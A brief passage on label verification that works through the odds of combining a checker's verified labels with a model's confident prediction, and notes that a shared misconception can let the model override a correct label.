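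Mahbub and colleagues fixed their verified labels, so the search could not have changed a wrong one. We could instead treat each verified label as strong evidence. A check with a 5% error rate gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of its answer. If the model gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the opposite answer, and its confidence is justified, the combined odds still favour the model's answer by about 5 to 1. If three independent checks with the same error rate all contradicted the model, the combined odds would favour their answer by about 69 to 1. But if the model's confidence comes from a common misconception, this method lets the misconception override a single correct label.
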